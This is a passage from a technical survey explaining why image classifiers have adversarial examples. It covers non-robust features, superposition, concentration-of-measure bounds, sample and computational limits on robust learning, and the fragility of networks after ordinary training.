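The averaging classifier is linear, and it fails as the linear explanation predicts. Small changes only have to overcome a gap of 0.03 because the classes differ so little in each weak feature. Tanay and Griffin's black and white half-images had no adversarial examples because each informative pixel differed between the classes by the whole brightness range.

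The example also explains transfer. Two classifiers trained on separate samples from this distribution will both rely on the weak features, so the same shift causes both to misclassify.

Tsipras and colleagues tested whether real data behave this way by training linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens in MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, whereas robust training ignored them. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when it was given only the better-correlated pixels. Adding more pixels raised accuracy on unaltered images but lowered robustness. This is good evidence for a linear model on a simple task, but the useful patterns in photographs are rarely single pixels, so researchers can't simply list them and delete the weak ones.

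### Rebuilding a dataset from a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by using features that a network had learned. They started with a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, meaning that each training step perturbed images to fool the current network and then trained it on those images. They treated the values in the last layer before the class scores as the network's features, and rebuilt each training image in three steps.

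1. Take a training image x with label y, and pick another training image at random as a starting point.
2. Adjust the pixels of the starting image by gradient descent until the robust network's features closely match those it computes for x.
3. Save the result with the label y.

Because the starting image is unrelated to y, any pattern left over from it should be useless for predicting the label. The new dataset should therefore contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on this dataset without any attacks and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network.

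| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised robust accuracy from almost nothing to 48% at the smaller budget. Longer attacks, with up to 2,500 steps of PGD, lowered that figure by at most two percentage points. So how fragile a network is after ordinary training depends partly on the data. But the new network is still far less robust than the one whose features it was supposed to learn, and the experiment doesn't explain why.

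### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The other experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images. For each CIFAR-10 training image, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class and ran PGD, with an l2 budget of 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned the image to that class. They then relabelled the image with the target class. A photograph of a cat perturbed towards "deer" became a training example for "deer", so the dataset looks mislabelled to a person.

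They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. With random target classes, it scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad groups of animals, it scored 87.9%. The perturbation was supposed to be the only link between each training image and its label, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

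When targets are chosen at random, a perturbation might also shift the robust features slightly towards the target. Goh showed that this leakage alone allows a small amount of test accuracy. To rule out this explanation, Ilyas and colleagues used a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one, so that all the cats are labelled as deer. A network that learned from the visible animal would then label real cats as deer and score close to zero. The new network instead matched the correct labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time. When a robust network supplied the perturbations, the new network matched the correct labels only 5.8% of the time and the shifted labels 65.5% of the time.

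This is strong evidence that some adversarial perturbations contain real, predictive patterns, which counts against explaining them all as overfitting or random flaws of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the relabelled images, and those that scored higher on the real test set were more susceptible to attacks transferred from the original network. We would expect this if shared features cause transfer, though with five architectures the result is only suggestive.

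The results do not show that every adversarial example uses such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks. A new network trained on those examples cannot learn to classify real images.

Researchers also disagree about how useful these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that they were much less useful under learning methods other than ordinary supervised training, which makes them look more like shortcuts for one kind of training. This makes them less valuable as a description of the image, but an attacker can exploit them as long as the network relies on them. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) found that such features also occur beyond everyday photographs.

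### Errors that belong to one network

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many attacks exploit non-robust features. They call a successful attack an "adversarial bug" if it exploits a blind spot of one particular network without adding or removing any predictive pattern.

Their test uses four more networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. If a perturbation changes a pattern in the data, these networks should respond to it too. Crawford and colleagues compare the average output of the four networks before and after the perturbation, and divide the change by the typical difference in output between unaltered images of the two classes. A score near 0 indicates a bug, while a score of 1 means the four networks respond as if the image had changed class.

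For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of the successful attacks at an l-infinity budget of 1/255 scored below 0.10. The share was 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at the usual budget of 8/255. The bugs still exist at 8/255, since every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed there, but with the larger budget an attack finds changes that lower its loss further. A defence that removed all the non-robust features would still leave the bugs for an attacker to find.

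The bugs are also less stable. Crawford and colleagues applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training to their adversarial images. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, while examples designed not to transfer returned to the original label 85.7% of the time. The attacker had not prepared for these transformations, however, so the result does not show that they would work as a defence.

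Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, removed many of the bugs. Against the weakest attacks, at 1/255, the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.01 fell from 23.1% to 0.5%, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. But at the standard budget of 8/255, robust accuracy remained below 1%. The average l2 perturbation needed to change the predictive features was 0.38 with and without the method, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

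Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment with rebuilt images. At 8/255, ordinary training on these images gave only 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They expected bugs to explain the gap, but only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10. The new network had apparently learned non-robust features again. They conclude that a robust network can build its features from many non-robust ones, so the rebuilt images still contain those non-robust features, and ordinary training can use them differently.

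The score's weakness is that it uses agreement between networks as a sign that a pattern is in the data. If one network learned a predictive pattern that the other four missed, an attack on that pattern would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that attacks probably fall on a continuous range between the two kinds. But when they repeated Nakkiran's test, a network trained on relabelled images with non-transferring perturbations scored 11.3% with random targets, close to guessing.

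### Features that share dimensions

A feature could also be fragile because of how a network stores it. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature also changes the measured values of others. This interference does little harm when few features are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks became more vulnerable to attack as the number of features per dimension rose, but left open how much this matters in practice.

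*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies an artificial task in which each input value is evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network must compress the input into fewer numbers than there are classes before it computes the class scores.

A made-up case with four classes and two dimensions shows what can go wrong. Give the classes the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and let x₁ to x₄ be the evidence for each, between 0 and 1. If the network computes the scores along the same directions, they are:

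score 1 = x₁ − x₃

score 2 = x₂ − x₄

score 3 = x₃ − x₁

score 4 = x₄ − x₂

For the input (0.50, 0.40, 0, 0), class 1 scores 0.50 and class 2 scores 0.40, so the network correctly chooses class 1. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.04 can change the input to (0.46, 0.44, 0.04, 0). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but its score is now 0.42 and the score of class 2 is 0.44. The network makes an error because evidence for class 3, which is irrelevant to the choice between classes 1 and 2, reduces the score of class 1. With four dimensions, each class could have its own direction, and the network would still choose class 1 for the altered input.

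Stevinson and colleagues derive the most effective l2 perturbation for such a network:

change to input i ∝ vᵢ · (w_target − w_source)

Here vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores input i, and the two w vectors are the directions along which it computes the scores of the target class and the original class. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those given by this formula. Some agreement is expected, since PGD follows gradients and the formula is the gradient of the score difference in a linear network. A more informative test removed the compression by using as many dimensions as classes, and 1,000 attempts then produced no adversarial examples at any perturbation limit tested.

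Attacks also transferred between networks that arranged their features similarly. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. As in the account of Ilyas and colleagues, the data cause the shared weakness, but here they do so by determining which features overlap.

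Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on real images, with a narrow layer before the class scores. They tested whether the overlap between class directions predicts how an attack shifts the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Accuracy on unaltered images was 58.7% with two dimensions and 89.3% with ten. In networks without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

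These correlations describe an attack's side effects, so they do not measure how many errors the overlap causes. The low values for networks with enough dimensions suggest that overlap between classes in the last layer explains little about attacks on them, though features in earlier layers could still interfere. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, and accept that other causes may dominate in some networks.

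Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, consider whether superposition may be the primary cause. In small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a network's internal values from a few active features at a time, and these worked better on more robust networks. That fits the theory, but adversarial training may have simplified the internal values in some other way.

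### Discarding features or separating them

If non-robust features cause the errors, a classifier can only correct them by giving up useful information. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the classifier has to ignore 10,000 features that would have raised its clean accuracy from 95% to 99.9%. Real robust networks also lose clean accuracy, but it is harder to establish how much of the loss comes from discarding features. Discarding non-robust features may sometimes help. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes this to non-robust features that point to the wrong class.

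If superposition makes features fragile, a network might become more robust without discarding them. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that decide the label, and fragile if it overlaps with them. A network with more dimensions could therefore keep the feature and stop it from interfering. But in a network of fixed size, less superposition means fewer features, so Gorton and Lewis expect robustness to reduce what the network can represent.

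Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained small networks on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. At every setting tested, adversarial training dropped all 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones, even where ordinary training kept all 100. But the experiment's design made this result likely, because the attacker could move the input a distance of about 1 and no weak feature was larger than 0.2. Keeping the weak features therefore had little value under attack.

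Extra dimensions completely solve the problem in the task Stevinson and colleagues studied, where a perturbation within the budget never makes one class's evidence look like another's unless it also changes the true label. They cannot solve it in the example from Tsipras and colleagues, where the attack makes the weak features indistinguishable from those of the other class before any network processes them. Photographs may contain both kinds of feature. Gorton and Lewis could not test whether separating ResNet18's features would make it robust, because they had no way to reduce superposition directly in that network.

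## Whether a robust classifier exists and can be learned

Giving a network more dimensions helps only if a robust classifier exists for real images and training can find it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four mutually exclusive reasons why every known classifier might have adversarial examples:

1. No robust classifier exists.
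2. Finding a robust classifier takes too much training data.
3. The available data would be enough, but finding a robust classifier takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right method yet.

Whether a robust classifier exists and can be learned depends on the perturbation budget. With an l-infinity budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust. With a budget of zero, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. Researchers disagree about the small budgets in between, such as 8/255.

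### Errors close to almost every point

The argument that no robust classifier exists rests on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that holds at least half of the probability is close to almost every point. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) expresses this with a concentration function α(ε), the largest share of the probability that can lie more than ε away from such a set. On high-dimensional spheres, α(ε) falls exponentially as ε grows.

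The squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so in 500 dimensions a typical coordinate is only about 0.045. However someone cuts the sphere in half, almost every point lies close to the cut. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use this bound for n dimensions, with distances measured along the surface:

share of the sphere farther than ε from a given half ≤ 0.63 exp(−(n − 1) ε² / 2)

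For n = 500 and ε = 0.2, at most 0.003% of the sphere lies farther than ε from a given hemisphere. This share is no larger for any other set that covers half of the sphere.

An accurate classifier makes errors on far less than half of its inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied how close a small set of errors must be. Their inputs lie on one of two spheres with the same centre, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. They prove that for any classifier with errors on the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of this order:

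z / √n

Here z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate. An error rate of 1% gives z = 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the average distance is about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate to about one in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million such points. It made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere. They then ran PGD with a projection that kept every altered point on its original sphere, so its true label stayed the same. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was 1.25 apart. Three different architectures all had errors about as far away as the theorem permits for their error rates, so rearranging the same amount of error would hardly have helped.

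The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and one exists for the two spheres, which compares the input's length with 1.15. Bubeck and colleagues make this objection. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a more general method that learns a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. Nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the closest training point, fails on the outer sphere. In high dimensions, a point there is about 1.84 from a random point on the same sphere but only about 1.64 from a random point on the inner one.

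Real images are also less symmetrical than a sphere. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the digits but is an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. A convolutional network they trained had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows errors to be about five times as far from the digits as that network's errors.

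Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to the cube of all possible images. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest density of that class, where 1 is the density of images spread evenly over the whole cube. For the l2 norm and n input values, they prove:

share of the class that is misclassified or within ε of an error ≥ 1 − U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

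If the images of a class filled half of the cube evenly, U would be 2. Every classifier would then fail on at least 87% of the class at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, and on at least 99.9% at a budget of 1.

Photographs fill a far smaller part of the cube, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. If the images of a class occupied only a tenth of the range in each of the 3,072 values, U would be at least 10 to the power of 3,072, and the bound would give no information for budgets below about 34. The whole cube is only about 55 from corner to corner. Shafahi and colleagues accept that their bound can be uninformative for a highly concentrated class. The bound is also weak for the l-infinity norm, which most published tests of robustness use. At a budget of 8/255 it is below zero even for U = 1, and they show that it cannot be made much tighter.

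Tanay and Griffin found that enlarging MNIST digits did not make a linear classifier more fragile. Shafahi and colleagues prove that enlarging images also does not lower the limit on how robust any classifier can be, if perturbations are measured relative to the image's length as a vector. They also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to CIFAR-10 images being more varied, which lowers the limit on robustness, but the comparison cannot rule out that the networks were more vulnerable only because CIFAR-10 is harder to learn.

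### What a smooth image generator would imply

The density of real images is unknown, so Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, start from a generator instead. They assume that every image comes from a smooth function of d random numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Generative networks produce images in this way, and the random numbers loosely correspond to factors such as lighting or the shape of an object. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the generator and no class takes up more than half of the probability, then for every classifier:

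share of images within η of a label change ≥ 1 − 1.25 exp(−η² / (2L²))

At η = 2L, the share is at least 83%. If the images are scaled to a typical length of √d, a perturbation of length 2L is small relative to them whenever L is much smaller than √d. For example, with L = 1 and d = 100, the perturbation is 20% of the typical image length.

Fawzi and colleagues estimated the limit on robustness for CIFAR-10 using a generator that takes 100 random numbers. By their estimate, a perturbation of at most 10% of the image's length changes the label for at least a quarter of the images. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5 has an l2 length of about 28, so 10% is about 2.8, more than five times the usual l2 budget. The limit therefore does not rule out a classifier that is robust at that budget. For a quarter of the images, a perturbation of 0.2% of the image's length was enough to change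 the label given by an adversarially trained network, and 0.02% was enough for an ordinary network.

The same theory gives another reason for transfer. It guarantees that a certain share of images have a perturbation that changes a single classifier's label. If two classifiers disagree on a share δ of the images, the guaranteed share with a perturbation that changes both labels is only 2δ lower. Accurate classifiers rarely disagree, so any two must have many adversarial perturbations in common, whatever features they use. This holds only at the distances in the theorem, so it can't explain transfer at much smaller perturbations.

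The theorem covers every classifier, including people, so Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people resist small perturbations, no smooth generator of very high dimension can describe natural images. Bubeck and colleagues suspect that a realistic generator would have a very large Lipschitz constant, which would make the limit on robustness too weak to matter. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that the natural images of a class may be a tiny part of the region that a network assigns to it. If they all lay far from the region's boundary, it would not matter that most other points in the region are close to the boundary.

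### How far apart image classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between classes in four image datasets, using the l-infinity norm. For each training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Usual budget |
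|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The measurements exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. In every dataset tested, images of different classes are more than twice the perturbation budget apart, so the balls of allowed perturbations around them never overlap.

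Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. The classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. If an attacker changes a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031, the image is still within 0.031 of its own class. If the classes are at least 0.212 apart, the changed image is at least 0.181 from every other class, so the label stays correct. Each distance changes by at most one unit per unit of change in the input, so the classifier comes from a function with a small Lipschitz constant.

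This classifier requires every possible image of each class, which nobody has. With only the training images, it becomes nearest-neighbour classification, and a new photograph of a cat may be closer to some dog in the training set than to any cat. Separation in the l-infinity norm is also easy to satisfy, since a difference in one colour value is enough to separate two images. The classes in any finite dataset are separated at some budget, provided no image appears under two labels.

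Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not the full distribution of images. Nearly identical images of different classes may exist, but they must be rare, or some would appear in the test sets. Yang and colleagues also report that other researchers estimated the lowest possible robust error on standard datasets using optimal transport, a way of pairing up images from different classes, and found it to be zero at the usual budgets. The nonexistence of a robust classifier is therefore a poor explanation for failures on these benchmarks. The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues proved does not arise there either, because it requires classes that an attack within the budget can make indistinguishable.

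### How much training data robustness needs

A robust classifier may exist but be hard to learn from the available images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analyse two classes whose d input values follow normal distributions, with mean θ for one class and −θ for the other, where θ has length √d. The standard deviation σ of each value is at most of order d^(1/4).

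A made-up case shows why robust learning takes more examples. Suppose each input has d = 10,000 values, which average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation σ = 5. A linear classifier can use a single example from the positive class as its weights. On average, each value adds 1 to the score in favour of the correct class, and the noise largely cancels over 10,000 values, so the classifier labels more than 99.9% of new examples correctly.

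The classifier's weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.1. An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can therefore lower the score for the correct class by 0.5 × 4.1 ≈ 2 per value. The evidence for that class is only about 1 per value, so robust accuracy drops to almost zero. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise, and the average size of the weights falls to about 1.5. The attack then removes only 0.75 per value, and robust accuracy exceeds 99%.

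The number of examples must grow in proportion to σ² to keep the noise in the weights at the same level. In the hardest case that Schmidt and colleagues consider, σ² is of order √d. They prove that low robust error then requires on the order of √d examples, although one example is enough for low ordinary error. For d = 3,072, √d is about 55. This number can't be used to predict how many extra photographs a network needs, because no image class is a single round cloud of normally distributed points.

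Bubeck and colleagues argue that a shortage of data is not the main obstacle. Suppose a set of classifiers, F, contains a robust classifier for every problem in some family. A learner with unlimited time can test every member of F on the training examples, under attack, and keep the best. The chance that a bad classifier does well by luck falls exponentially with the number of examples, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of F. The hard cases that Schmidt and colleagues use include about 2^d possible problems, so on the order of d examples are enough.

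The logarithm of the size of F can still be large. If F contained every network with ten million 32-bit weights, the natural logarithm of its size would be about 220 million, so the guarantee would require at least hundreds of millions of images. Fewer images may be enough, since similar guarantees for ordinary accuracy also greatly overestimate the number needed.

The argument also fails if the family of problems is too large. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes problems with d input values in which the sign of the last value always gives the label. A learner easily finds a linear classifier with perfect clean accuracy, and a classifier with perfect robust accuracy exists for every problem in the family. But if an attacker can reverse the last value, a robust classifier has to rely on the other d − 1 values, and the correct label can be any function of them.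 With 20 such values, each either high or low, there are about a million combinations, and knowing the labels of some doesn't help predict the others, so a learner has to see most of them. Images are more regular than this, but nobody knows how much more regular their robust features are.

### Whether practical networks are large enough

A robust classifier may exist but be too complicated for a network of practical size to represent. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies ReLU networks on two well-separated classes. A moderately large network can be robust on all its training images, but for some problems, low robust error on new images requires a network whose size grows exponentially with the data dimension. This is true even for some problems where a linear classifier is perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs.

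When the last value reveals the label, for example, a network needs only that value for clean accuracy, but for robust accuracy it has to represent an arbitrary function of all the other values. The number of combinations of these values doubles with each one added, so a network whose size grows only polynomially with d cannot represent all such functions.

Real images may be easier if they lie close to a surface whose dimension, k, is much smaller than the number of pixel values, d. Li and colleagues prove that for data on a k-dimensional surface, a network whose size is exponential in k is enough, and that some problems need exponential growth in k. If k is 20 and d is 3,072, 2 to the power of k is about a million, while 2 to the power of d has 925 digits. All these lower bounds concern the hardest problems of their type, so they show that separated classes do not guarantee a small robust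 network, but not that photographs need a huge one.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derive a bound that applies to every sufficiently spread-out dataset with noisy labels. If a network with p parameters fits n points in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least of this order:

L ≥ √(nd / p)

The proof of the law combines concentration of measure with counting. If the inputs are scaled to a length of about 1, a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average at most points, so it can hardly fit random noise in the labels. The probability that one fixed function fits the noise at n points is roughly exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters of limited size can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit the noise, p has to be at least about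 nd/L², which means L has to be at least about √(nd/p), as the law states.

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images and d = 3,072 values per image, so nd is 153.6 million. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors. Its last column assumes that the images effectively vary in only 100 dimensions.

| Parameters | Lower bound on L for d = 3,072 | Lower bound on L for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 10 |
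| 1 million | 12 | 2.2 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.71 |
| 153.6 million | 1.0 | 0.18 |

If the classifier's score has a Lipschitz constant of L = 12, it can change from −1 to +1 over a distance of about 0.16, whereas two random inputs of length 1 are about 1.4 apart. Many models can fit the labels with one parameter per training image, but a smooth fit needs about d parameters per image, where d is the input dimension.

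Three of the law's assumptions limit what it implies for CIFAR-10. First, the network has to fit noise in the labels, but most CIFAR-10 labels are unambiguous. Second, the weights have to be of limited size, because a network could otherwise store a great deal of information in a few extremely precise numbers. Third, the bound nearly disappears for large networks if the images effectively have few dimensions, as the last column shows, and nobody has measured their effective dimension in exactly the sense the theorem needs. In addition, the Lipschitz constant is the function's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, so a large value does not prove that the function is steep near a typical test image.

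Despite these limits, both results are evidence against the idea that robustness requires a simpler network. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, concludes from such results that robust training needs both more data and more parameters. Mądry and colleagues likewise found in experiments that they needed larger networks to withstand strong attacks. A network may need more representational power to be smooth near the images and still separate all the classes, and removing nonlinear units would reduce that power.

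### Learning from averages

Bubeck and colleagues favour the explanation that finding a robust classifier takes too much computation. They support it with a constructed problem that is easy to learn when robustness isn't required. A learner with unlimited time could find a robust classifier for this problem from few examples, but finding one with limited computation is very hard.

Their proof uses the statistical query model, in which the learner never has access to individual examples. Instead, it can query the average of any function of an input and its label, to within a small error. Many standard algorithms fit this model, including gradient descent, because the gradient of the loss is an average over the data.

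The construction relies on distributions that have nearly the same averages but lie in different places. In a one-dimensional example, a value from class A is −1 or +1 with equal probability, while a value from class B is 0 with probability 2/3 and −√3 or +√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both classes have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a third moment of 0, like a standard normal distribution. A learner that uses only the averages of x, x² and x³ cannot tell the classes apart, even though every value from one is at least 0.73 away from every value from the other. The averages first differ at x⁴, where they are 1 for class A and 3 for class B.

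Bubeck and colleagues use a more elaborate version that matches many more moments, and hide it among d dimensions. In a few secret directions, the two classes follow slightly blurred distributions like A and B. In all other directions, both classes follow the same normal distribution. There are exponentially many choices of secret directions, nearly at right angles to one another, and each query gives information about only a tiny fraction of them. The learner therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are extremely precise.

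One more input value makes the problem easy to learn when the classifier doesn't need to be robust. This value is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other, so a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly. An attacker who can change the input by more than ρ can erase this difference, so a robust classifier has to use the secret directions, where the classes are much farther apart. With unlimited computation, a learner could find these directions from about d examples by trying every possibility.

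Algorithms that look at individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification, fall outside the statistical query model. Bubeck and colleagues believe that their problem is hard for these algorithms too, but have not proved it. They also acknowledge a larger gap, that nobody has shown a similar result for natural distributions.

In the artificial problem, it is hard to find a robust classifier even slightly better than chance. On CIFAR-10, however, Ilyas and colleagues used adversarial training, which relies on gradient descent, to train a network with robust accuracy far above chance. At least some robust features of photographs are therefore easy to find. The rest could still be as hard to find as the secret directions, but the theorem gives no way to check.

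### The networks that ordinary training finds

If robust networks can be learned and only the right method is missing, something about ordinary training should lead to fragile networks instead. Training starts from random weights, and a series of proofs shows that networks with random weights are fragile. Daniely and Schacham proved in 2020 that most random fully connected ReLU networks of constant depth have adversarial examples at an l2 distance of about ‖x‖/√d from an input x, provided the layers narrow towards the output. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri nearly removed the condition on width, and Montanari and Wu removed it entirely.

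Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extended the results to convolutional networks, but with larger perturbations. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (February 2026), Daniely and Mehalel reduced the perturbation size to ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the smallest possible. They also proved that a single gradient step finds such an example with probability at least 95%.

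Their proof is a precise version of the linear explanation. With high probability, a random network has three properties:

1. Its output at the image has at most some constant size a.
2. Its gradient there has at least some constant length C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

Moving against the gradient over that distance therefore changes the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is enough to reverse its sign. The distance stays constant as the number of pixels increases, while the image's length ‖x‖ grows. For a CIFAR-10 image with typical values around 0.5, ‖x‖/√d is about 0.5, the same as the usual l2 budget. The theorem does not specify a constant factor, so the match may be a coincidence.

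Some of Daniely and Mehalel's assumptions exclude common image classifiers. The depth must stay constant, the layers must not widen much, and the activation function must be smooth, which rules out ReLU but allows smoothed versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold for ReLU as well. The most important assumption is that the weights are random, because a network with random weights has not yet learned to classify. The theorem shows that the network is fragile before training, so training has to make it robust, but it does not show that training will fail to do so.

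Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study where training ends. Their setting is easiest to understand in an idealised case. Take m training images of length √d that are all at right angles to one another, half of them in each class. The most robust linear classifier for these images has its boundary at a distance of √(d/m) from each. A two-layer ReLU network can do better with one unit per image:

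score = Σ yᵢ ReLU(xᵢ · x / d − 1/2)

Only unit i is active at image xᵢ. If a perturbation is shorter than √d/2, that unit stays on and the others stay off, so the label cannot change. With d = 3,072 and m = 100, this network is robust to perturbations of length up to about 28, compared with 5.5 for the linear classifier.

Vardi and colleagues prove that gradient training nevertheless leads two-layer ReLU networks to solutions about as fragile as the linear one. Once a network fits all its training images, further training raises the scores relative to the size of the weights. The solutions this favours combine many training images in each unit, so a perturbation that moves slightly against all of them at once changes the label. Training makes the gap between score and threshold wide relative to the weights, but this doesn't put the decision boundary far from the image.

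The theorem requires training images that are nearly at right angles to one another. CIFAR-10 cannot satisfy this, because it has 50,000 training images and only 3,072 directions can be at right angles in its input space. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) relax the condition by using clustered data, where only the cluster centres have to be nearly at right angles. The trained network then classifies new inputs accurately but remains fragile, even though a robust network exists. Both papers demonstrate a mechanism that might also operate in deep image classifiers, but they assume two-layer networks and gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

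Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, criticise the dependence on nearly perpendicular data and analyse a case with as many images as dimensions. Each of d random images has its own class, and the network outputs exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. A classifier that chose the nearest image would tolerate a perturbation of about √(2d)/2, or 39 for d = 3,072, but the network fails under a perturbation whose size doesn't grow with d. To output exactly 0 for every other image, the network has to rely on the part of an image that no combination of the other images can reproduce, and with d images in d dimensions that part is tiny. Gao and colleagues therefore describe some non-robust features as compressed parts of robust ones, and argue that a defence should extend these compressed features rather than delete them.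 But one image per class is far from the usual task, and a network doesn't need exact zeros to choose the right label.

The two concentric spheres can be used to test directly whether ordinary training preserves a robust solution once it has one. Gilmer and colleagues used a network with quadratic units, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 numbers. The network makes no errors exactly when all 500 lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, the network learned such a boundary. With a million examples, 325 of the numbers fell outside this range, and adversarial examples existed even though the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰.

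They then started the same training from a perfect boundary. The average loss continued to fall, but after 1,000 steps the attack found errors again. The loss falls as the model becomes more confident on typical points, and training raised that confidence by moving the boundary across the sphere in places where random points almost never land.

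## Training a network on adversarial examples

On the concentric spheres, errors returned because ordinary training almost never samples the places where they form. Adversarial training adds those places to the training data. Its aim is to find weights with a small robust risk:

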